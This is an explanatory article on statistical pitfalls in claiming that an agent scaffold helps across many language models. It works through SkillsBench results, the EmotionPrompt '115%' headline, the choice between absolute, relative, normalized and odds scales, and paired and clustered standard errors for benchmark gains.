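# Statistical pitfalls in claiming that a scaffold helps across many language models

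## What it means to say a scaffold helps many models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its scaffold is everything people put around it to get useful work out of it, such as instructions, tools, stored notes, and a control program that calls the model repeatedly until a task is finished. Researchers who build a new scaffold often test it on several models and report that it improves performance "across models". That phrase can refer to at least four claims, and evidence that settles one may have little bearing on the others.

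### Scaffolds, harnesses and configurations

A scaffold can be a single sentence, such as "Check each step before you answer" added to every arithmetic question. The model still answers in one call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats such a call as the limiting case of an agent, where an agent is a system that wraps model calls in interaction with the outside world.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a larger example, a research agent that works through a web browser. A planning component has the model list searches to run. The control program then runs a loop in which the model proposes an action, such as opening a page or extracting the text of a PDF, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. The loop ends when the agent has answered the questions or hits a time limit. Standing instructions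 tell the model to prefer primary sources, and a final check tests whether the pages it cites support what it wrote.

Some authors use "scaffold" only for what they assemble before the model starts, and "harness" for the software that then runs the model. Gertler and colleagues find that the two overlap in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during a run. The two words can therefore serve as synonyms. A configuration is one model in one particular harness.

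A benchmark score describes a particular combination of model and harness. Gertler and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks. They call the difference sixfold, which on the benchmark's 50 tasks means six solved instead of one.

### The grid of results

A multi-model claim usually rests on a grid whose rows are configurations and whose columns are tasks. For each cell, the experimenters run the configuration on the task several times, since a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. They fill the whole grid twice, once without the scaffold being tested, for a baseline, and once with it.

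To summarise a row, they average the repeated runs of each task and then average over the tasks. This gives two success rates per configuration. The gain is the rate with the scaffold minus the rate without it, in percentage points. (Authors also divide the gain by the baseline, for a relative gain, or by the baseline's failure rate, for a normalized gain.)

### SkillsBench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, filled in such a grid for "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference files, that an agent can open while it works. One skill, for example, explains the standard statistical method for estimating flood risk from river data. Both conditions use the same harness, so the scaffold being tested is the folder of skills alone.

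The June 2026 version of the benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from software engineering to finance. Each task runs in a sealed software environment, and a script grades the result. Li and colleagues ran 18 configurations on every task, three times without skills and three times with them, for a total of 9,396 runs. The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The script can award partial credit, so this "pass rate" is an average score. The share of runs that fully solved the task rose from 31.3% to 47.7%.

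| Harness | Model | Baseline (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | +15.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 66.5 | +19.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 61.2 | +18.2 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 60.8 | +24.8 |
| OpenHands | GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | +25.7 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | +8.4 |
| OpenHands | Kimi K2.6 | 33.4 | 54.0 | +20.6 |
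| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | +11.1 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M3 | 29.7 | 53.0 | +23.3 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | +19.0 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | +23.2 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | +7.1 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | +13.6 |
| OpenHands | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5 | 44.7 | +17.2 |
| OpenHands | Grok 4.3 | 22.8 | 41.7 | +18.8 |
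| OpenHands | GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | +11.5 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | +16.8 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | +4.1 |
| Mean | | 33.9 | 50.5 | +16.6 |

Li and colleagues computed the gains before rounding, so a few differ by 0.1 from the subtraction of the printed rates.

The 18 rows cover only 15 models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each appear twice, once in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and once in their maker's own harness. All three gained more in the maker's harness. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gained 18.2 points there and 11.1 in OpenHands. The other twelve models ran only in OpenHands, so the grid provides no evidence on whether their gains depend on the harness. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, avoids this gap by running every model under every harness.

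The gains in the table also depend on how the tasks and skills were chosen. During construction, reviewers ran candidate tasks with and without skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference, so some of the average gain comes from task selection. The skills were better than most, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the benchmark's quality scale, against 6.2 for publicly available skills in general. Li and colleagues call this "an optimistic scenario". *SkillBuffBench* adds that most existing evidence on skills comes from tests where someone had already picked the right skill for the task, whereas in ordinary use an agent chooses from whatever its user has installed.

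The table is one of several snapshots. The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from February 2026, reported a mean gain of 16.2 points across seven configurations on 84 tasks. *SkillsBench v1.1*, a page by BenchFlow, the group that maintains the benchmark, describes a public leaderboard recomputed on June 16, 2026 with 24 configurations. The nearly equal means of the two papers, 16.2 and 16.6, are weaker confirmation than they look, because all the models and the set of tasks had changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current task list with an earlier 86-task snapshot and found 79 tasks in common, some of them with altered instructions, skills or environments.

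### How exact the numbers are

If Li and colleagues reran their experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would probably not score exactly 16.0% and 20.1% again. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives it as *s*/√*n* for the average of *n* independent measurements with standard deviation *s*, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If many teams repeated an experiment and each built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

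Li and colleagues compute their error bars as 1.96√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of runs (87 × 3 = 261). For Flash Lite this gives 16.0% ± 4.4 without skills and 20.1% ± 4.9 with them. If the two rates were independent, the 4.1-point gain would have a standard error of about 3.4 points and an interval from −2.5 to +10.7.

That interval is rough for two reasons. First, the 261 runs are three repeats of 87 tasks, and Krishnamachari warns against counting repeats of one thing as independent evidence, an error called pseudoreplication. Second, the two rates come from the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired comparison in such cases, which takes the difference task by task and gives a smaller standard error whenever tasks that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other.

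"Endless repetition" is also ambiguous, since it could mean repeating the same 87 tasks or continually drawing new tasks of the same kind. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards agency's guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks, calls the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it has to account for which questions happened to be in the test. The evidence can therefore show a clear difference between two models on the fixed questions without showing which is better on questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) targets generalized accuracy by default, treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set.

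Likewise, a claim about a scaffold can cover only the models tested (the rows of the grid) or models in general.

### Four readings of "helps across models"

The weakest reading of the claim is that the average gain over the tested models is above zero. This can be true even if many models get worse. If a scaffold added 30 points to ten models and took 5 points from the other eight, the average gain would be 14.4 points. Supporting this reading requires an estimate of the average gain and its standard error.

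SkillsBench passes this test comfortably. Each task's gain, averaged over the 18 configurations, fell between −7.4 and +92.6 points. Numbers in that range with a mean of 16.6 have a standard deviation of at most 43 points. The standard error over 87 tasks is therefore at most 4.6 points, which puts the mean gain more than three standard errors above zero. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because it depends on which rows are included and how the tasks were screened. Counting each model once, in OpenHands, lowers the mean gain to 15.7 points.

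A stronger reading is that every tested model gains. A single model that doesn't gain would make this false, so the average can't establish it. Li and colleagues write that every one of the 18 configurations "improves with curated Skills", which is true of the measured rates but less certain for the underlying rates. The rough intervals for Flash Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash (+7.1) include zero, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.8 (+8.4) barely does. A paired analysis might exclude zero for some of these models. More runs on these three configurations would test the claim better than any number of extra runs on GLM 5.1.

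The claim that at least some stated number of the models gain, for instance twelve of fifteen, falls between these two. It allows for a few failures, but it requires separate evidence for each model and a correction for testing many models at once, which a partial conjunction test provides. By the rough formula, a row's gain is distinguishable from zero if it exceeds about 8.6 points, as it does in 15 of the 18 rows. Those 15 rows contain only 12 different models, so reporting "15 of 18 models" would count three of them twice.

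The last reading is that a new, untested model would gain. Most readers care about this one, since they will probably use the scaffold with a model that came out after the experiment. It also requires the most from the analyst, who has to estimate how much the true gains differ from model to model and use that spread to calculate a prediction interval for the next model's gain. There also has to be some reason to think the new model resembles the tested ones, and the SkillsBench table offers little. Its 15 models are not a random sample. They come from eight companies, models from the same company may share training methods, and Li and colleagues note that Anthropic trained its Claude models with the skills format in mind.

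Such a forecast would have failed on this benchmark. In the February table, the smallest gain among seven configurations was 13.6 points. A reader who expected future models to gain at least that much would have been wrong about five of the 18 rows in June, when the smallest gain was 4.1 points. Changes to the tasks may explain part of the difference, but a user of a new model also faces new tasks.

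Newer evidence is encouraging but incomplete. *SkillsBench* (2026), a leaderboard that the evaluation company Vals AI updated on November 19, repeats the experiment with three runs per task in each condition and includes many models released since June. Its chart of gains covers ten of the 36 configurations, and all ten gained between 17.6 and 25.4 points. Seven of them do not appear in the June table under the names Vals AI uses. The chart is sorted from largest gain to smallest, so the ten it shows may well have the largest gains of the 36. For Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Vals AI lists a score with skills but does not list a gain.

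Even for the same model, the measured gain can differ considerably between evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands gained 13.6 percentage points from skills in Li and colleagues' runs and 21.2 in Vals AI's. Its scores with skills were similar, at 47.2% and 49.1%. The gains differed mostly because the baseline was 33.5% in Li and colleagues' runs and about 27.9% in Vals AI's.

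## Percentage points, relative gains and odds

The two measurements of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ more when the gain is a percentage of the baseline, at 41% in the runs by Li and colleagues and 76% in Vals AI's. Vals AI's lower baseline raises its percentage in two ways, by making the gain larger and the divisor smaller.

Both calculations are correct. A success rate is a proportion, and there are several legitimate ways to compare proportions. People who agree on every score in a table can still disagree about which model a scaffold helped most if they use different scales.

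### Four scales

Let *b* be the baseline success rate and *s* the success rate with the scaffold, both as fractions. GLM 5.1 went from 32.7% to 58.4% with skills, and the size of that gain differs depending on whether it is measured in percentage points, as a relative gain or in odds.

| Scale | Formula | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 100 × (*s* − *b*) | +25.7 |
| Relative gain | (*s* − *b*) / *b* | +79% |
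| Normalized gain | (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) | 38% |
| Odds ratio | [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)] | 2.9 |

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure. GLM 5.1's odds were 0.49 without skills and 1.40 with them, an odds ratio of 2.9, but success became only 1.8 times as likely. The two factors are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. A medical tutorial, *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, illustrates this with hospital readmissions in two groups of 200 patients. With 15 readmissions in one group and 10 in the other, the rates differ by a factor of 1.5 and the odds by nearly the same factor. With 150 and 100, the rates still differ by a factor of 1.5, but the odds differ by a factor of 3. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns in its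 handbook that many authors have misread odds ratios as ratios of rates.

Relative gain is the proportional increase in successes, and normalized gain is the proportional decrease in failures. Skills multiplied GLM 5.1's successes by 1.79 and its failures by 0.62, so the relative gain was 79% and the normalized gain was 38%. Dividing 1.79 by 0.62 gives the odds ratio. Cochrane's handbook notes that reviewers of medical trials can likewise compare the rates of an event or the rates of its absence, and that the two summaries sometimes differ dramatically.

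### What each scale holds constant

The choice of scale matters most when someone applies a result to a model with a different baseline. Suppose we know only that the SkillsBench average rose from 33.9% to 50.5% with skills. The table below gives the predicted scores with skills for models at three other baselines. Each prediction assumes that the gain stays the same on one of the scales.

| Baseline | Same gain in points | Same relative gain | Same normalized gain | Same odds ratio |
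|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.6% | 14.9% | 32.6% | 18.1% |
| 60% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| 90% | 106.6% | 134.1% | 92.5% | 94.7% |

Each column corresponds to a different idea of how skills work. A constant gain in points would mean that skills let every model solve the same additional share of all tasks. A constant relative gain would mean that the extra successes are proportional to the model's success rate without skills. If skills let each model solve a fixed share of the tasks it would otherwise fail, the normalized gain would be constant, and weak models would gain the most points. With a constant odds ratio, the gain in points is largest for models with mid-range success rates and shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%.

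Two of the columns produce impossible scores for a strong model. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* gives the general rule that a ratio of rates can never exceed 1 divided by the baseline. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands started at 51.5%, so even a perfect score would have been a relative gain of only 94%. MiniMax M2.7 had a relative gain of 93% when it went from 18.1% to 34.9%. Ranking models by relative gain therefore puts strong models at a disadvantage.

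Researchers in physics education have argued for years about whether the normalized gain avoids this dependence on the baseline. Li and colleagues took their formula from that field, where Hake introduced it in 1998 to compare courses by students' test scores before and after teaching. According to *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), Hake favoured it because in his data it seemed not to depend on how much a class knew at the start. Nissen and colleagues later argued that it does depend on the starting score. Coletta and Steinert replied that the apparent bias came from a variable missing from Nissen's analysis, and gave five examples without the bias. No formula guarantees independence from the baseline, so researchers need to check for it in their own data.

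The SkillsBench gains vary on all four scales. They range from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, from 17% to 93% in relative terms, and from 5% to 39% as normalized gains, with odds ratios from 1.3 to 2.9.

### Different winners from one table

The following five rows of SkillsBench include the leader on each scale.

| Configuration | Baseline to skills (%) | Points | Relative gain | Normalized gain | Odds ratio |
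|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7 to 58.4 | **+25.7** | +79% | 38.1% | **2.9** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 to 60.8 | +24.8 | +69% | **38.7%** | 2.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1 to 34.9 | +16.8 | **+93%** | 20.5% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7 to 54.1 | +8.4 | +18% | 15.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0 to 20.1 | +4.1 | +26% | 4.9% | 1.3 |

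Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GLM 5.1 in normalized gain is too small to mean anything. Ten other configurations gained more points than MiniMax M2.7, but it leads in relative gain because its baseline was the second lowest of the 18.

The last two rows swap order between absolute and relative gains. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the equivalent of about seven more of the benchmark's 87 tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved fewer than four more. Flash Lite's relative gain was larger, 26% against 18%, because it solved so few tasks without skills.

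To check whether such reversals are possible for two models, compare their relative gains and then their normalized gains. If both favour the same model, so will percentage points and odds. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* compared how much different age groups benefited from COVID-19 treatment and found that the answer depended on whether it used death rates or survival rates. The paper proves that if the ratio of death rates and the ratio of survival rates agree on which of two groups benefited more, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree as well.

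With rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, all the measures in that study agree five times out of six. They agree less often in SkillsBench, where about 46 of the 153 pairs of configurations (30%) change order between relative and normalized gain.

It would thus be accurate to say that skills in SkillsBench added 16.6 points, made the models 49% better, made them up to 93% better, or removed a quarter of their failures. Reporting "up to 93%" adds a separate source of exaggeration because it picks the largest of 18 results.

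### Where "115%" came from

The distortion can be much larger when baselines are close to zero, as in a headline from 2023. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; a different group from SkillsBench's) tested a very small scaffold called EmotionPrompt. The researchers wrote 11 additions to a prompt, most of them encouragement or pressure, such as "This is very important to my career", and placed one at a time after the original instructions.

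The study tested six models, from Flan-T5-Large, with 780 million parameters, to GPT-4. The tests used 24 simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection, such as giving the plural of a word, and 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. Each task had two starting prompts, one written by human experts and one generated by a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer. The abstract reports a "relative performance improvement" of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

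Li, Wang and colleagues do not state the formula behind these two figures. One can reconstruct it from their main table of results, which gives average scores over the six models. The BIG-Bench part looks like this:

| Starting prompt | Without addition | Average of 11 additions | Best addition | Relative gain, average | Relative gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | +4.4% | +17.3% |
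| Machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | +117.6% | +212.6% |

The mean of 17.3% and 212.6% is 115%. Averaging also reproduces the other headline figure. Instruction Induction had four settings, since the experimenters ran each kind of prompt with and without worked examples. The best additions produced relative gains of 7.0%, 7.4%, 9.2% and 8.4%, which average 8.00%.

*NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares two authors with EmotionPrompt, tested discouraging sentences and reported relative improvements of 12.89% and 46.25% on the same two collections. Applying the reconstructed procedure to its table gives exactly those figures, which supports the reconstruction.

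So the 115% is an average of two percentages, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the machine-written prompts. Even with the best addition, those prompts scored only 7.47, below the 10.16 that the human-written prompts scored with no addition. Replacing a machine-written prompt with a human-written one would have improved results on these tasks more than adding an emotional sentence to it.

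With the human-written prompts, the average addition raised the score by 0.45 points on a scale where a human expert scores 100. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) criticised the original paper for featuring the best addition. They recalculated the improvement using the average of all 11 and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all benchmarks, which match the figures for the human-written prompts alone. They also failed to replicate the effect with newer models.

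Choosing the best of 11 results inflates the headline gain, but most of that gain comes from the small baseline. For the machine-written prompts, the score averaged over every addition still more than doubled, from 2.39 to 5.20. Averaging the two relative gains in that column of the table gives 61%.

The paper's terminology adds to the difficulty because Li, Wang and colleagues use "Relative Gain" for a simple subtraction. Vicuna's "Relative Gain" of 9.58, for example, is a gain in points.

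### Scores that start at chance

The BIG-Bench scores are so low partly because a score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. A model that does worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions gets a negative score. This adjustment makes sense for judging ability, but it makes ratios between scores hard to interpret.

On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average. A scaffold that raises accuracy from 26% to 28% produces a relative gain of 8%. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the same results become 1.3 and 4.0, a relative gain of 200%, even though the model's answers are the same. The difference changes much less, from 2 points to 2.7.

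Several of the models in the EmotionPrompt study scored about as well as random guessing. With human-written prompts, Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 1.56, averaged over the study's additions to the prompt, which is a relative gain of 2,500%. Flan-T5-Large fell from 4.66 to 2.63, BLOOM did not change, and the other three models gained between 4% and 17%. The mean of the six relative gains is 414%, while the mean score rose by 4.4%.

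The relative gains for machine-written prompts are even stranger. Vicuna went from 0.03 to 4.26 with its best addition, a relative gain of 14,100%. Llama 2 improved from −0.16 to 2.05, but its relative gain is negative because the formula divides a positive change by a negative baseline.

### Averages of ratios

Computer engineers ran into this problem when they compared machines by timing a set of programs, dividing each time by that of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that using the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and they recommended the geometric mean instead.

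If a scaffold doubles one model's score and halves another's, the two ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests a 25% improvement. With the scaffolded runs as the baseline, the ratios become 0.5 and 2, so removing the scaffold also appears to bring a 25% improvement. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ratios, is 1 in both directions.

Using the geometric mean doesn't fix the problem with the EmotionPrompt headline. The geometric mean of the two BIG-Bench ratios, 1.173 and 3.126, gives an improvement of 91%. Like the arithmetic mean, it weights both ratios equally, even though one of them has a baseline of 2.39. It also requires positive scores, so it can't be used for a model that starts at −0.16.

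Averaging the scores before dividing produces a more stable figure. The two baselines add up to 12.55 and the two best results to 19.39, an improvement of 55%. Mathematically, this is a weighted mean of the separate relative gains, with the baselines as weights:

(Σ*s* − Σ*b*) / Σ*b* = Σ(*b* × relative gain) / Σ*b*

A model with a baseline near zero has almost no influence on the ratio of averages, but it can dominate the average of relative gains. In SkillsBench the two methods nearly agree, at 49% for the ratio of averages and 53% for the average of relative gains, because no configuration started below 16%. The corresponding normalized gains are 25.1% and 25.5%. Li and colleagues report the 25.5% figure and explain how they computed it.

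Relative gains can also mislead when comparing papers. Wang and colleagues compared their 46.25% relative gain with the earlier 115% and concluded that EmotionPrompt was much stronger on BIG-Bench. In points, however, NegativePrompt gained more. Its best additions raised BIG-Bench scores by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 3.4 in the EmotionPrompt study. The NegativePrompt study had higher baselines, partly because it left out BLOOM and partly because Llama 2 scored 10.14 without any addition, compared with 0.06 in the earlier study. Such a large difference for a model of the same name suggests that the two studies ran it differently, so neither comparison is good evidence of which sentences work better.

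### How relative figures affect readers

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* reviewed 35 studies, with 83 comparisons, of how people respond to the same medical result presented on different scales. It gives the example of a drug that reduces the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. An advertiser could say that the drug cuts the risk by 50%, or that it prevents fractures in 5% of the people who take it.

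Readers judged the effect to be larger when they saw the relative figure, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the wide 95% confidence interval (0.03 to 0.79) makes the size of this difference uncertain. They were also more willing to adopt the treatment, by 0.66 standard deviations (0.51 to 0.81). They understood the result about equally well in either format, and health professionals reacted much as patients did. None of the studies measured what people did afterwards.

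The choice between relative and absolute figures can matter even when the effect is very small. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, the protocol for a study of medical reviews, cites evidence that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as reducing it from 2% to 1%, although both descriptions can apply to the same drug.

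The participants in these experiments were judging treatments, and engineers reading about scaffolds may not respond to the same degree. Still, professional training offered little protection in medicine. In computer systems research, Gernot Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of practices that should count against a paper in review, includes "Relative numbers only".

### Choosing a scale

In medicine, relative scales have the advantage that effects measured on them tend to vary less from trial to trial. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews on three scales: the difference in points, the ratio of rates and the odds ratio. For each scale, they calculated *I*², the percentage of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than sampling noise. *I*² was noticeably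 higher for the difference in points than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably lower in 10% to 15%.

Zhao and colleagues present this as supporting evidence rather than settled fact, because *I*² is imprecise, especially with few trials. The finding also concerns treatments and patients, so it gives some reason to expect, but does not prove, that a scaffold's odds ratio will carry over to a new model better than its gain in percentage points.

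Based on evidence of this kind, Cochrane's handbook advises reviewers to combine trials on a relative scale, then convert the result into an absolute difference at a stated baseline. The average scores in SkillsBench correspond to an odds ratio of 2.0, which means about 8 extra percentage points for a model that starts at 10%, 15 at 60% and 5 at 90%. The handbook cautions against trying every scale and keeping the one on which the results look most consistent, since that can make the combined estimate seem more precise than it is.

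The scale a reader needs also depends on the use. Someone with a fixed list of jobs needs the gain in points, because it gives the number of additional jobs the system will finish. The relative gain suits someone who pays per run and cares about the cost of each success. If a run costs the same with and without skills, MiniMax M2.7's 93% relative gain means that each solved task costs about half as much with skills, even though the model still fails almost two thirds of the time.

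When success rates are near 100%, the relative reduction in failures is often the most informative figure. A scaffold that raises a model's success rate from 96% to 98% adds only 2 points, a relative gain of about 2%, but it halves the failures and the work of finding and repairing them. Medical evidence gives some support to this choice. According to Cochrane, when a treatment aims to prevent a bad outcome, ratios of bad-outcome rates vary less between trials than ratios of the rates of avoiding it.

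EmotionPrompt's results on Instruction Induction show how normalized gain can change the interpretation of a result. With the best addition to human-written prompts, Vicuna gained 9.6 points from a baseline of 44.9% and ChatGPT gained 4.3 points from a baseline of 75.2%, but each removed about 17% of its failures. Li, Wang and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT, BLOOM and GPT-4 might have gained little because their high baselines left less room to improve. That explanation works for ChatGPT but not for BLOOM, which gained half a point from a baseline of 50.3%, removing only 1% of its failures, or for GPT-4, which removed 4%.

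Small changes produce large normalized gains near the top of the scale, just as they produce large relative gains near the bottom. On a benchmark of 87 tasks, a rise from 96% to 98% is fewer than two tasks, so one lucky run or one faulty grading script could produce a large part of a "50% reduction in failures". Losses also look extreme, since a fall from 98% to 96% is a normalized gain of −100%.

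## How uncertain the gain is for a single model

A gain of two tasks out of 87 could come from the scaffold or from luck. Judging which is more likely requires a standard error for the gain. This depends on the two success rates and on how many tasks had different outcomes with and without the scaffold, so it can't be calculated from the success rates in a results table alone.

### Counting the disagreements

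Suppose experimenters run a model once on each of 100 tasks without a scaffold, and once on each with it.

| | Solved with scaffold | Failed with scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without scaffold | 35 | 5 |
| Failed without scaffold | 15 | 45 |

The model solves 40 tasks without the scaffold and 50 with it, a gain of 10 points. The outcome is the same both times on 80 tasks, so the gain comes entirely from the other 20.

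To find the standard error, give each task a difference of +1 if only the scaffolded run solved it, −1 if only the baseline run did, and 0 otherwise. Let *w* be the number of tasks scored +1, *l* the number scored −1, and *n* the total. The mean difference is (*w* − *l*)/*n*, which is the gain, and the mean squared difference is (*w* + *l*)/*n*. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance. Dividing that by *n* and taking the square root gives

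paired standard error = √(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*

In the example this is 4.4 points, for a 95% interval of 1.5 to 18.5 points. The unpaired formula uses only the success rates *b* and *s*:

unpaired standard error = √([*b*(1 − *b*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] / *n*)

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval of −3.7 to 23.7, which includes zero. It in effect assumes that whether the model solves a task without the scaffold is unrelated to whether it solves that task with the scaffold. If that were true, the outcomes would differ between the two conditions on about 50 tasks instead of 20, and the paired formula would also give 7.0.

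Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought both formulas into language model evaluation from the literature on experiment design. The paired version also covers partial credit and repeated runs. Each task's difference is its average score across runs in one condition minus its average in the other, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the *n* differences divided by √*n*.

On small benchmarks the bell curve behind these intervals can be a poor approximation, so McNemar's exact test is safer. If the scaffold had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. When 20 disagreements split 15 to 5, *p* = 0.041, because 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 4.1% of the time. Five disagreements that all favour the scaffold give *p* = 0.0625, so the test needs at least six disagreements to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

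The exact test gives fewer false positives than its threshold allows. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates an average false positive rate of 2.0% across 9,595 scenarios at a 5% threshold. It recommends a "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided *p*-value and gives 0.027 in the example.

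### Noise from runs and noise from tasks

Some of the disagreements come from randomness between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), with ten runs of each combination. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

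Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself exactly, did not remove the variation. In one case, two such runs produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run ended with a code change in the wrong place, and the second solved the task.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If results on individual SkillsBench tasks varied as much between runs, a gain measured on 87 tasks with three runs per condition would have a standard error of about 3 points from run-to-run variation alone.

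The choice of tasks also adds noise. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) separated the sources of variation for four models answering questions in several languages. Average scores differed between languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, resampling the test questions typically moved the score by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and having the model answer again moved it by 0.4 to 0.8. The mix of languages in the benchmark therefore affected scores far more than randomness in the model's answers.

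### Why three runs are not three tasks

The two kinds of noise shrink at different rates. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of an average score over *n* tasks with *T* runs each as

variance = σ<sub>b</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(*nT*)

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, and σ<sub>w</sub>² measures how much repeated runs of one task differ. Extra runs reduce only the second term. A thousand runs of one task would measure that task's success rate very precisely but provide almost no information about other tasks.

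*Adding Error Bars to Evals* considers a case where the models' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. By its formula, going from one run per task to three cuts the variance by 44%. Tripling the number of tasks instead would cut it by 67%, and no number of extra runs can cut it by more than that.

Li and colleagues treated all 261 runs as independent when they calculated their error bars. The effect of this depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. If SkillsBench falls in that range, its error bars for a score should be 27% to 60% wider to cover other tasks of the same kind. The interval for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite without skills would grow from ±4.4 points to between ±5.6 and ±7.0. For a rerun of the same 87 tasks, the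 published interval would instead shrink to between ±2.1 and ±3.7.

The mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula in one passage but explain in another that pooling the runs violates the assumption of independence.

For a gain, counting runs as tasks makes the rough interval too narrow, while ignoring the pairing makes it too wide. If task difficulty varies equally with and without the scaffold, these errors cancel when the chances of success in the two conditions have a correlation of 2/3 across tasks. At lower correlations, the rough interval is too narrow. Skills probably lower the correlation in SkillsBench because they made some nearly impossible tasks easy, such as an intrusion-detection task whose average pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%. The project has published its individual results, so anyone can calculate the paired intervals.

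For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks reduces uncertainty more than repeating the same ones. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs. Spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 then lowers the standard error by 68%.

### Tasks that fail together

Even different tasks may not be independent. If a benchmark asks ten questions about one passage and the model misreads the passage, it may get all ten wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this. For a gain, it first subtracts the mean gain from each task's difference and adds up the results within each group *c* of related tasks, for a total *D*<sub>c</sub>:

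clustered standard error = √(Σ *D*<sub>c</sub>²) / *n*

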